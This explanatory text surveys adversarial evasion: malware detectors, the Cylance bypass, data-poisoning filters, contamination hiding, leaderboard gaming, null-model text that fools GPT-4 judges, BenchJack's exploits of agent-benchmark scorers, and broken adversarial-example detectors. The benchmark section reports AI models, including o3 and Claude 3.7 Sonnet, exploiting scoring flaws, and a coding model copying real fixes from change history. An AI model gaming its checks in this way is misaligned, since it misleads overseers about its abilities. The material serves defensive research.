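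For AdvDroidZero, which needs only the detector's output, they also estimated how much the evasion rate overstates the attack's success. Within 40 queries, 84% of its apps evaded Drebin. Multiplying by the share of tested apps that still worked gives a success rate of about 48%. This assumes that the apps that evaded Drebin were as likely to work as the tested sample. Without that assumption, if 84% of a group evade and 56% work, the share that do both could be anywhere from 40% to 56%.

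Attacks can still evade the detectors when the altered apps are checked to see whether they work. By the same method, the black-box version of DroidBreaker had an estimated success rate of 86% against Drebin, and 78% against the detector that resisted it best on newer apps. DroidBreaker succeeds partly because it makes smaller changes. Its white-box version altered 8.6 components per app on average and made the file 0.17% larger, while Pierazzi and colleagues' repaired attack altered 913.5 components and made the file about 24% larger.

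### The Cylance case

An attacker can sometimes change what a filter measures without changing the code that carries out the attack. In July 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber demonstrated this on CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network to classify programs. They added certain text to malicious files, and the product accepted most of them.

According to the researchers' figures in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, the method worked on all of the top ten malicious programs for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The whole project took about a week. CERT Coordination Center's official warning, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), gives the reported success rate as about 85% and the rate in Cylance's own tests as 50%. Even at a 50% success rate,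 an attacker would have needed little effort, because the method did not require rewriting the malware.

BlackBerry (2019), Cylance's parent company, denied that the bypass was universal and said it defeated one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. The company added checks for tampering, adjusted the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features easiest to tamper with. The CERT Coordination Center expected these changes to stop the published attack and make similar ones harder to find, but judged that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It based that judgment on attacks in other fields, such as face recognition, and knew of no public evidence on whether program files were equally easy to alter.

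Scano and colleagues have since provided some evidence for Android apps. They altered 100 malicious apps and uploaded them to VirusTotal, a website that runs about 70 antivirus scanners on each file, using only the number of scanners that flagged each version to guide their changes. With at most ten queries per app, they lowered the average share of scanners that flagged an app from 27% to 13%. Giving the apps a new digital signature, with no change to the code, lowered the share to 22%, about a third of the total drop. These scanners and files differ from Cylance's, so the figures cannot show how well Cylance's patch worked.

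### Poisoned data that passes a filter

Poisoned training data works if it changes what a model learns. Developers can screen training data for unusual examples and discard them, so an attacker needs poisoned examples to resemble clean data. But the more closely they resemble it, the less they should change the model.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested how much damage an attacker could still do. Their attacker could add up to 3% of poisoned examples to a training set. The defender then applied one of five filters, discarded the most unusual 5% of examples in each class, and trained a simple classifier on the rest. The attacker's problem combines the two conditions for a successful attack:

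maximise L(θ), subject to D ⊆ F

D is the set of poisoned examples, F is the set of examples the filter accepts, θ is the model trained on the clean and poisoned data together, and L(θ) measures that model's errors on test data.

Koh and colleagues' attacks raised the error rate of a spam classifier trained on the Enron email collection from 3% to 24%, and that of a classifier that sorted IMDB film reviews into positive and negative from 12% to 29%. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if it did serious damage whichever of the five filters the defender used. None of the earlier attacks they tried could evade the filters, because their designers had mostly ignored such defences.

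The new attacks did less damage on two other data sets. One attack raised the error on photos of dogs and fish from 1% to 8%, and it barely affected a classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s.

The five filters differed greatly in how much they helped. One, which discarded examples far from their nearest neighbours, added almost nothing to the defence. An attacker can get past it by placing several poisoned examples close together. Koh and colleagues prove that this clustering need not weaken the attack. For two common types of classifier and a fixed, convex set of accepted examples, copies of two poisoned examples, one in each class, can have the same effect on the model as any more varied set of the same size.

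A filter that discarded examples far from the average of their class was essential, because distant examples can change a model as much as the attacker likes. Another useful filter checked each example's position along the line between the averages of the two classes. Without this second filter, the attack raised the error on handwritten digits to 4% with only 1% poisoned data. The line is roughly the direction in which the classes differ, so poisoned examples that stay within normal limits along it are probably less able to make the model confuse the two. The filter gave less protection on the Enron data, where the attacker had more than 5,000 word counts to work with.

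Koh and colleagues gave their attacker the clean training data, the training procedure and the test set. A real attacker would usually know less and might do less damage, but practice may make up for some of the missing knowledge. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, by Balcells Obeso and colleagues, describes an October 2026 stress test at Anthropic in which repeated practice against a data screen eventually produced harmful training data that passed it.

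### Poisons adapted to TraceGuard

In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tried to build a filter around the properties that poisoned examples must have to work. A small set of poisoned examples can change a model only if they reinforce one another often and strongly enough, so they usually have to share something, such as a phrase or a false link between one kind of image and text about something else.

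TraceGuard looks for such links in collections of images paired with text. It ranks each pair on six measures, including how often its phrases recur elsewhere and whether similar images also have similar text. It then discards groups of pairs that rank high on several measures. Across 19 attacks not adapted to it, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. The best competing filter removed 46.9% of the poisoned examples and 23.0% of the clean ones.

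Li and colleagues then adapted three of the attacks with full knowledge of the filter. BadCLIP++ targets models that match images with text, MP-Nav targets models that write about images, and TGB targets image search. They slightly changed the poisoned images, varied the wording of the text, or did both. They also trained models on the adapted data without any filter to see whether the adaptation alone had ruined the attack. The table gives averages over three training runs, with four alternative wordings wherever the text varied. Success is the share of trials in which the model gave the attacker's chosen result.

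| Attack | Adaptation | Success without the filter | Poisoned examples removed | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++ | None | 87.4% | 100% | 4.2% |
| | Images | 8.8% | 99.7% | 9.4% |
| | Text | 87.3% | 100% | 9.0% |
| | Both | 8.1% | 1.0% | 10.2% |
| MP-Nav | None | 94.3% | 100% | 0.7% |
| | Images | 3.9% | 75.0% | 0.8% |
| | Text | 95.4% | 100% | 0.7% |
| | Both | 2.6% | 80.0% | 1.0% |
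| TGB | None | 26.5% | 100% | 1.6% |
| | Images | 14.8% | 16.9% | 21.1% |
| | Text | 17.4% | 23.8% | 14.3% |
| | Both | 18.8% | 23.8% | 20.1% |

Counting only the poisoned examples that pass a filter can make an ineffective attack look successful. When the researchers changed both images and text in BadCLIP++, 99% of the poisoned examples passed the filter. But even with no filter, the adapted attack succeeded only 8.1% of the time, compared with 87.4% for the original. Models trained after TraceGuard had removed every poisoned example still gave the attacker's result 4% to 9% of the time, so the adapted poison may have had no effect.

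Changing the images also stopped MP-Nav from working, and the filter still caught most of the poisoned examples. Changing only the wording left both attacks as strong as before but did not help them evade the filter.

The results for TGB were different. With two alternative wordings, TraceGuard removed only 12.7% of the poisoned examples, and the attack succeeded 33.9% of the time without the filter and 16.5% with it. The standard deviation of the 33.9% figure is almost 19 percentage points, so the adapted attack was not necessarily stronger than the original. Under the six other adaptations, the average success rate without a filter fell to between 11.5% and 19.1%, so evading the filter may have weakened the attack here too. It is clearer that the filter failed, because it removed less than 30% of the poisoned examples under every adaptation of TGB, and success rates after filtering ranged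 from 11.9% to 30.3%.

The original TGB examples were probably detectable because they repeated a phrase. In an earlier test, phrase frequency alone identified all of the TGB poison at a false positive rate of 5%. The attack apparently did not need exact repetition. BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav seem to have depended more on mismatches between images and text, which the researchers could not reduce without weakening the attacks. A more skilful attacker might be able to, and Li and colleagues do not claim that every successful evasion must weaken the attack.

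A filter's catch rate can be as misleading as an attacker's pass rate, because the few poisoned examples the filter misses can be enough for the attack to work. TraceGuard removed 91.3% of the poisoned examples in an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, but the attack's success rate went from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate experiment, removing only the examples TraceGuard had detected left a success rate of 79.0%, while removing all the poison lowered it to 1.6%.

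### What the payload cannot do without

A filter is hard to fool when it measures something the payload needs to work. In terms of the two conditions, any change that brings s(z) below τ then also pushes w(z) below m. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, distance from the class average came close to being such a measure, because poison that stayed near the average could do only limited damage. By contrast, the features that Skylight Cyber exploited in Cylance's product could be changed without breaking the malware, which runs just as well with extra text in the file.

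Working programs can look very different, so it is hard to find a property of a file that an attacker can't change without breaking the program. The black-box version of DroidBreaker altered more than 300 components per app on average, and 46 of the 50 apps tested still behaved like the originals. A rewritten text can keep its meaning while losing the traits that AI-text detectors measure, and a redesigned protein may keep its function even when a screening program does not recognise the DNA sequence that encodes it.

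A filter could instead run a program and record what it does. This record reflects the payload more closely, but it also includes actions the payload doesn't need. Rosenberg and colleagues describe an earlier attack of theirs that changed a malicious program's sequence of system calls while preserving its function. To withstand such changes, the filter would have to focus on the few actions the payload requires. Ransomware, for example, has to make the victim's files unreadable before it can demand money for them.

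Ordinary encryption software also makes files unreadable to anyone without the key, so blocking every program that does this would produce many false positives. The property a filter checks for therefore has to be rare among harmless inputs as well as necessary to harmful ones. TraceGuard produced false positives because ordinary captions also repeat phrases and sometimes fit their images badly. It discarded 5% to 10% of the examples in unpoisoned collections drawn from a single source, and 20% in those drawn from several.

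A filter can fail to detect a property that meets both requirements, even when the property is still present. TraceGuard uses a publicly available model to judge whether images and texts are similar. When Li and colleagues replaced that model with a closely related one, the share of BadCLIP++ poison that TraceGuard removed fell from 100% to 1%, although the poisoned examples were unchanged.

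## Gaming benchmarks and leaderboards for AI models

A benchmark is a set of scored tasks, and a leaderboard ranks AI models by their scores. High scores attract customers and investors, so a developer can gain by raising a model's score without making the model better. The developer is then the adversary, and alters the model or its submitted answers. Malware altered to evade a filter is useless to its author if it no longer runs, but a model that does well only on the benchmark can still earn its developer a high rank.

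Developers can train a model on a benchmark's questions, publish only the best of many results, exploit faults in the scoring, or use repeated scores to work out hidden answers.

### Training on the questions

Many benchmarks are public so that anyone can test a model on them, which means their questions and answers may end up in the web text that language models learn from. Researchers call this contamination, and it often happens by accident. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) cites two examples from developers' own reports. Meta found that more than 10% of the test questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, were highly contaminated for its Llama 2 models. OpenAI found 25% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, in GPT-4's training data.

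Developers usually check for contamination by searching for matching text. GPT-3's developers looked for 13 consecutive words that appeared in both a test question and the training data, and GPT-4's looked for 50 matching characters. These searches are fast, but they miss reworded questions. One question in GSM-8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, is about a woman whose ducks "lay 16 eggs per day". In Yang and colleagues' reworded version, the ducks "produce 16 eggs each day", and the other sentences change in similar ways. The numbers and the answer ($18) stay the same, but a search for ten matching words finds nothing.

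Yang and colleagues had a language model reword the test questions from three benchmarks until a text-matching check no longer flagged them. They then trained small models on the reworded questions and tested the models on the originals.

| Benchmark | Model | Score before | Score after training on reworded questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| GSM-8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7% | 95.3% |
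| HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0% | 81.1% |

GPT-4, a far larger model, scored 67.0% on HumanEval at the time. Even training on a Chinese translation of MMLU raised the Llama model's score on the English questions to 80.9%.

A developer can find reworded questions by searching for similar meaning instead of identical words. But different questions on the same subject also resemble one another, so a search broad enough to catch rewordings produces many false positives. Yang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 decide whether each test question matched the training examples most similar to it. They found between 8% and 18% of HumanEval in two widely used collections of training data, and 12.8% in a collection that GPT-3.5 had written. A developer who trains on AI-generated text can therefore pick up reworded test questions without meaning to.

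Outsiders can rarely run such a check because few developers publish their training data, so they have to look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour. Many detectors measure how well the model predicts the text of a test question, since a model should predict a sentence better if it was trained on it.

Dekoninck, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy*, tested seven of these detectors. They trained five small models on data that included half of the questions from each of four benchmarks, either in the original wording or reworded by GPT-4. In the runs below, each question appeared five times. The detection figures are for one model, Llama 3.1 8B, at a false positive rate of 5%.

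| | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain on questions in the training data | 36 points | 13 points |
| Average gain on the other half of the questions | 9 points | 7 points |
| Share of training questions found by the best detector | 40% | 7.5% |

A detector that guessed at random would find 5%, so rewording made the detectors almost useless. Rewording also removed nearly two thirds of the gain, much as a spammer makes an advertisement less effective by toning it down.

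The models also improved on the half of the questions they had never seen, presumably because questions in the same benchmark are alike. Developers who discover contamination often report the score on the remaining clean questions, but these results suggest that this score can also be too high.

By 2025, many leading models were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers often train them first on worked solutions, then with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, found that the second stage can hide contamination from the first. They put half of the questions from six benchmarks into the first stage and ran ten contamination detectors. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, several simple detectors scored about 0.73,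 and the best scored 0.89. Reinforcement learning on clean questions lowered all ten scores, and longer training lowered them further.

Most of the advantage in benchmark scores remained after reinforcement learning. After the first stage, the contaminated version of one model averaged 47.2%, compared with 38.4% for a clean version. After reinforcement learning, the averages were 45.6% and 40.5%. The gap shrank from about 9 points to 5, which was still large enough to matter on a leaderboard.

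The concealment seems to come from a common rule in reinforcement learning that limits how much each update can change the model. A simpler method without the rule left the contamination as detectable as before, and adding the rule made detection harder. The researchers also gave finished reasoning models a final round of training on benchmark questions with worked solutions. Most detectors then did little better than chance, because the models had also become more confident on similar questions they had not seen.

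These experiments show that a developer could hide contamination, but not how many have done so. Dekoninck and colleagues reviewed published descriptions of models and concluded that most developers were probably negligent rather than dishonest, since few described any effort to remove test questions before training.

### Publishing only the best entry

Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard that began in 2023, has no fixed list of questions to train on. Visitors type in any request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a rating for each AI model. On the usual scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

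*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests and found that some companies were testing many unreleased versions of a model at once. In a three-month period shortly before the release of Llama 4, Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard and Google had 10. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories. A company could publish only the variant with the highest score.

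This raises the published score even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose each variant has the same true rating μ, and chance in the voting adds an error with a standard deviation of σ. The expected score of the best of N variants is

μ + σ × e(N)

where e(N) is the expected value of the largest of N random draws from a standard normal distribution. Singh and colleagues' own entries had margins of error of about 21 points. If these are 95% intervals, σ is about 11 points.

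| Number of equally good variants | e(N) | Expected gain when σ is 11 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

The gain from extra variants rises quickly at first and then slows, so a limit of two or three would remove much of it. Singh and colleagues proposed a limit of three at a time and a ban on withdrawing scores.

They also submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

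LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed much of the paper in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. This is correct, since two copies with errors of 11 points each will typically differ by about 12. But a company exploits this noise when it enters several variants and keeps the one that scores best.

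The two sides also disagreed about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect and reported, in one passage, a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants and, in another, about 50 points from 20 variants. LMArena replied that the simulation's spread of scores was arbitrary, and put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

The formula supports LMArena on this point. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants would require the scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points (100 divided by 1.54), six times the noise in the voting. The variants would then have to differ greatly in quality, and most of the gain would be real. If the true ratings have a standard deviation of τ, the expected gain is e(N) × √(σ² + τ²), and the fraction due to luck is σ² / (σ² + τ²), which is about 3% when σ is 11 and the total standard deviation is 65. LMArena similarly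 argued that private testing helps companies find their best model, as a good benchmark should.

The effect of luck also shrinks as new votes arrive. If a company picks a variant after 2,000 votes and the released model collects 2,000 more, the boost from luck in its combined score falls by half. LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes after its release. It also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for.

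The programmer and blogger Willison criticised an earlier reply from the operators for ignoring the unpublished scores. If a company tests 27 variants and publishes one, the public never sees the other 26 scores, which would reveal a lot about how reliably the company builds good models. The operators' planned label would not disclose those scores.

Private testing also gives companies data. A developer that runs its own model receives every request that visitors send to it, and Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data. To test how much this data helps, they trained a model on mixtures containing different shares of it. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, an automated benchmark built from Arena requests. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and 500 fixed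 questions, so the result is weak evidence about how people would vote. Singh and colleagues are also not neutral, since several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, though they disclosed this in the paper.

### Exploiting the scorer

Human votes are slow to collect, so some benchmarks use a language model as the judge. AlpacaEval 2.0 contains 805 instructions. For each one, a 2023 version of GPT-4 compares the tested model's answer with a reference answer and picks the better one. The score is the share of comparisons the tested model wins, adjusted for the length of its answers.

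In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) entered "null models", programs that return the same text whatever the instruction, in a benchmark judged by GPT-4. Any human judge would reject every answer. When the text only praised itself, GPT-4 also rejected it more than 99% of the time. The researchers then wrote a text that imitated the layout of the form in which GPT-4 received the answers, so that GPT-4 would confuse the fake parts of the form with the real ones. This text won 76.8% of comparisons, and 86.5% after an automated search used GPT-4's responses to improve it.

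| Benchmark | Best verified model at the time | Null model |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 57.5% | 86.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 82.6% | 83.0% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 8.96 | 9.55 |

The researchers could query the judge, but they assumed that the benchmarks' instructions were secret and practised on a different, public collection, so keeping the instructions private would not have stopped them. The benchmark's designers had added an adjustment for length to make gaming harder, but it helped the null model because its text was short. Without the adjustment, the null model's win rate was 76.9%.

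Zheng and colleagues call their study a proof of concept. Anyone who read the submissions would have noticed 805 identical answers, but they warn that an adversary could use a language model to write less obvious answers.

Benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, usually check results with a program instead of a judge. For example, an agent might have to fix a bug, and the benchmark then runs tests on the repaired code. In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published an audit of eight such benchmarks. According to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026), the researchers' program solved none of the tasks but scored 100% on five benchmarks, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld. GAIA tests general assistants, and OSWorld tests the use of desktop software.

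*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), released the next month, describes the team's method and covers ten benchmarks that overlap only partly with the first eight. The team's tool, BenchJack, directs a coding agent through three stages. The agent maps how the benchmark scores results, searches for weaknesses, and then writes and runs a program that exploits them. It must start the benchmark in the official way and use only information and actions available to a model during a normal test.

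BenchJack achieved near-perfect scores on every one of the ten benchmarks except AgentBench, which combines several kinds of task. The score on OSWorld rose from 73% in April to above 90%. The team sorted the 219 flaws it found into eight classes. The last column of the table lists the benchmarks where each class was mainly responsible for the high score.

| Weakness | What goes wrong | Main weakness in |
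|---|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the scoring program share an environment, so the agent can alter the scoring | SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, SkillsBench, Terminal-Bench |
| Answers within reach | The agent can find the reference solution on its computer or online | MLE-Bench, WebArena |
| Running the agent's code | The scoring program executes something the agent supplied | NetArena, AgentBench |
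| Manipulable AI judge | Text in the answer influences the model that marks it | None |
| Weak text matching | An answer passes if it contains certain words | WebArena |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | An agent can meet the formal conditions without doing the task | MLE-Bench |
| Trusting the agent's output | The scoring program believes results that the agent can change | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, OSWorld |
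| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task does not require | None |

SWE-bench Verified, which uses real bug reports from open-source software, can be exploited with little effort. The benchmark runs its tests in the same environment as the agent's fix and accepts the results without checking them. A nine-line file in the submission was enough to change every reported result to a pass.

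An audit by a tool built to cheat does not prove that any published score was false, but there is evidence that models under test also exploit scoring flaws. Wang and colleagues cite a finding by the evaluation group METR that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in more than 30% of runs. They also describe IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model whose developer reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had found about a quarter of its correct answers by looking up the real fix in the software's change history. A developer may therefore publish an inflated score without intending to cheat.

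To test whether these weaknesses could be fixed like ordinary software faults, Wang and colleagues had a coding agent repair each benchmark and then ran BenchJack again. Nearly all the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones. Only four of the repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. The researchers attribute the remaining flaws to design choices that would have to be undone, rather than to bugs that could be patched.

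The repairs worked well on four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After up to three rounds, fewer than 10% of their tasks were exploitable, and BenchJack could no longer exploit any in WebArena or OSWorld. The weaknesses in these four look like ordinary faults. Where the agent and the scoring program share an environment, a repair may block one way of altering the scoring but leave many others, so the designers would have to move the scoring somewhere the agent cannot reach. The researchers made and tested all these repairs themselves with the same coding agent, so a different attacker might still find a way into the repaired benchmarks.

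Faulty scoring is also common when nobody is trying to exploit it. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, an earlier review, reports implementation flaws in more than half of the agent benchmarks it examined. One of them, τ-bench, let agents pass by doing nothing. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in 2026 after an internal audit. According to Buntz, the audit found flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it examined.

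### Hidden answers and repeated scores

Machine-learning competitions publish the test items but keep the correct answers secret. Contestants submit predictions, see their score and try again, so they can learn about the answers much as a spammer learns about a filter by querying it. Whitehill (2018), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, showed that very few scores can be enough to do this.

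Many competitions on the website Kaggle ask for probabilities and score them by log-loss. The penalty for each item is −ln(p), where p is the probability the contestant gave to the correct answer. The score is the average penalty, so lower is better. Whitehill gives an example with two items, each of which belongs to class A, B or C. The contestant chooses probabilities so that the penalty is 2, 1 or 0.70 for the first item and 8, 4 or 0.02 for the second, depending on the correct class. Each pair of correct answers then produces a different score, so the contestant can work out both answers from the score.

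| | Second item is A | Second item is B | Second item is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First item is A | 5.00 | 3.00 | 1.01 |
| First item is B | 4.50 | 2.50 | 0.51 |
| First item is C | 4.35 | 2.35 | 0.36 |

A reported score of 3.00 therefore means that the first item is A and the second is B.

Whitehill used this method in a 2017 competition to classify medical images for cervical cancer screening. The test set had 512 images in three classes, and contestants could submit up to five times a day. Most of Whitehill's submissions tested six images at once, which have 3⁶ = 729 possible combinations of answers. For images not yet tested, Whitehill gave each class a probability of one third, which adds the same known penalty whichever class is correct. Fewer than 100 submissions revealed all 512 answers. Whitehill reached fourth place out of 848 without downloading the training images or building a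 classifier.

Kaggle based the final ranking on a larger test set, and it had never used three quarters of those images for the scores it reported. Whitehill had no information about the unused images and fell to 225th. The attack also depended on precise scores. The overall scores for the closest of the 729 combinations differed by only about 0.00002, so rounding to three decimal places would have hidden many of the answers.

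Rounding is less effective against a cruder attack described in *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015). Suppose a competition has 4,000 hidden yes-or-no answers. The contestant submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that score better than 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each item. Each kept set agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. By a rough calculation, 400 submissions would produce answers that score about 57% on the leaderboard, although the contestant has learned nothing that would help with new items. In general, the inflation grows in proportion to √(k/n) for k submissions and n hidden answers.

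Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it is clearly better than the contestant's previous best. The organiser chooses a step size η. For each submission, the program does the following:

1. It calculates the submission's loss, a measure of error between 0 and 1, on the hidden answers.
2. If the loss is more than η below the best loss reported so far, the program rounds it to the nearest multiple of η and reports it as the new best.
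3. Otherwise, it reports the old best again.

Suppose η is 0.01 and a contestant's submissions have losses of 0.300, 0.296, 0.293 and 0.288. The contestant sees 0.30 three times and then 0.29. The leaderboard doesn't show the small improvements in the second and third submissions, which may have been luck.

The guarantee concerns the gap between the loss on the leaderboard and the true loss of the contestant's best submission so far, meaning its expected loss on new items. For a well-chosen η, Blum and Hardt prove that with high probability this gap never exceeds a constant times

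(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

This holds even if the contestant uses every earlier report to design the next submission. With 4,000 hidden answers, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises this limit by about 11%. On an ordinary leaderboard, the same increase can make the score inflation from the random-guessing attack about ten times as large.

The proof relies on how little the contestant learns. The reported loss lies between 0 and 1 and falls by a full step of η each time it changes, so it can change only about 1/η times. Every other report repeats an old number. This leaves relatively few possible sequences of reports, and so relatively few submissions that a contestant could design in response. With enough hidden answers, none of those submissions is likely to look much better than it is.

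The guarantee covers the worst case and is loose for small test sets. With 4,000 answers and 100 submissions, the expression above is about 0.15 before multiplying by the constant factor. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than √(log(k)/n), so a very accurate leaderboard requires more hidden answers.

An organiser may not know which η to choose, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets the step from the data. It requires a new submission to beat the previous best by more than the standard error of the difference between the two. In their simulation of the random-guessing attack, this version showed only a small bias, while the ordinary leaderboard's scores became badly inflated. They also reran 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The only change in the final top ten was that sixth and eighth place swapped,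 so honest contestants would have lost little.

A contestant with several accounts can learn more, because each account gets its own reports. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of hidden answers needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard instead of one for each team. This works no matter how many accounts a contestant has.

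Whitehill wrote that the Ladder could have prevented the attack on the screening competition, but knew of no competition that used it in 2018.

### Held-out and renewed questions

The final ranking in the screening competition was sound because it depended mostly on answers that no contestant had been able to probe. Benchmark designers can also withhold the questions, so that developers cannot train on them, or replace the questions regularly. Yang and colleagues recommend new exams that are each used only once, as in programming contests.

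Someone other than the developer has to run a held-out test. Dekoninck and colleagues point out that developers of closed models will not hand over their models without a guarantee that the details stay secret. The tester can instead send the questions to a model on the developer's computers, but then the developer receives them, just as companies receive visitors' requests from Chatbot Arena. The developer can record the questions and train its next model on them. A held-out set is therefore most trustworthy the first time a developer's model is tested on it.

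Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Berkeley team could examine the scoring programs because they were public. If a private benchmark had similar flaws or wrong reference answers, outsiders would see only the scores and have to trust the organisation that produced them.

When a benchmark regularly replaces its questions, the used ones can be published for outsiders to check, but scores become harder to compare. Suppose a model scores 62% on 200 questions in January and its successor scores 66% on 200 new questions in July. The July questions may simply have been easier. Even if they were equally hard, the 4-point difference could easily be chance, because each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points. The tester can run both models on the July questions if the older one is still available, but the newer one may have trained on earlier questions of the same kind. Dekoninck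 and colleagues warn that this can create a false impression of progress. They add that good questions take time to write, so frequently updated benchmarks tend to be less carefully made.

New or secret questions do not fix a faulty scoring program. Zheng and colleagues' null models won without access to the questions, and an agent that can change its own test results does not need to know the task. New questions also do not prevent selective publication, since Chatbot Arena's visitors were writing new requests every day while Meta tested its 27 variants.

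## Why defences pass fixed tests and fail against attackers who adapt

Researchers also use benchmarks to test filters and other defences. Many are static test sets, which are fixed collections of attacks gathered before the defence existed or without regard to it. A defence can stop nearly every attack in such a set and still do little against an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs or tunes for that defence.

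Suppose an email provider tests the simple filter described earlier on 1,000 advertisements from last year, and it blocks 990. The provider can expect to block about 99% of spam as long as spammers keep sending similar advertisements. But a spammer who has read the word list will put "meeting" and "invoice" in every message. No message with both words can score more than 4, so the filter will block none of them. Testing the filter on another 100,000 old advertisements would make the 99% estimate more precise, but the provider still wouldn't learn how well the filter works against this spammer.

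### The record with image classifiers

Researchers first saw defences fail this way with adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people see no difference but a classifier mislabels them. By 2017, most attempts to make classifiers label such images correctly had failed, and researchers were trying to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all ten.

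Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors against attackers who did not know the detector existed, attackers who knew how it worked but had no copy of it, and attackers who knew everything about it. A detector by Grosse and colleagues caught 98.5% of altered handwritten digits when the attacker did not know about it. An attacker with full knowledge succeeded every time, with alterations only about 10% larger on average than those needed to fool a classifier with no detector.

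Another of the ten detectors ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and rejected an image if the answers varied too much. It caught 60% of the images in Carlini and Wagner's first adapted attack. They traced the attack's weakness to the formula their program minimised, which combined quantities of very different sizes. With a better formula, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported a fairly robust defence. They still considered this the only detector of the ten that was not completely broken, because the attack needed alterations about five times as large on colour photographs, though people could not see even these.

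A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) explained in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* why so many defences looked stronger than they were. An attack program that follows the gradient gets stuck if the gradient is missing, random or misleading. A defence can cause this, for example by passing the picture through an operation that has no gradient before classifying it. The attack then fails in testing, but images that fool the classifier still exist, and another method may find them.

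Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that their designers had presented as safe against white-box attackers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially. One defence resized each picture and added a border at random. Its designers' strongest attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 32.8%, and they dismissed a stronger attack as computationally "impossible". When Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random versions of the picture, their attack reduced accuracy to zero.

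One of the two defences that did not rely on this effect was adversarial training, which generates new attacks against the model throughout training and teaches the model to resist them. A model trained this way kept 47% accuracy on small colour pictures under attack. It had to resist attacks that changed whenever it did, rather than a fixed collection. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still holds up in tests, but it works poorly for large models, gives little protection against other kinds of alteration and lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

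Athalye and colleagues also published five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, and cautioned that the list might not cover every case. One sign is that random guessing finds successful attacks where the gradient finds none. Another is that an attack fails even when the attacker may change the picture as much as they like. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that researchers had begun to treat this fixed list as a sufficient test, and that it missed some cases, so a weak defence could pass it.

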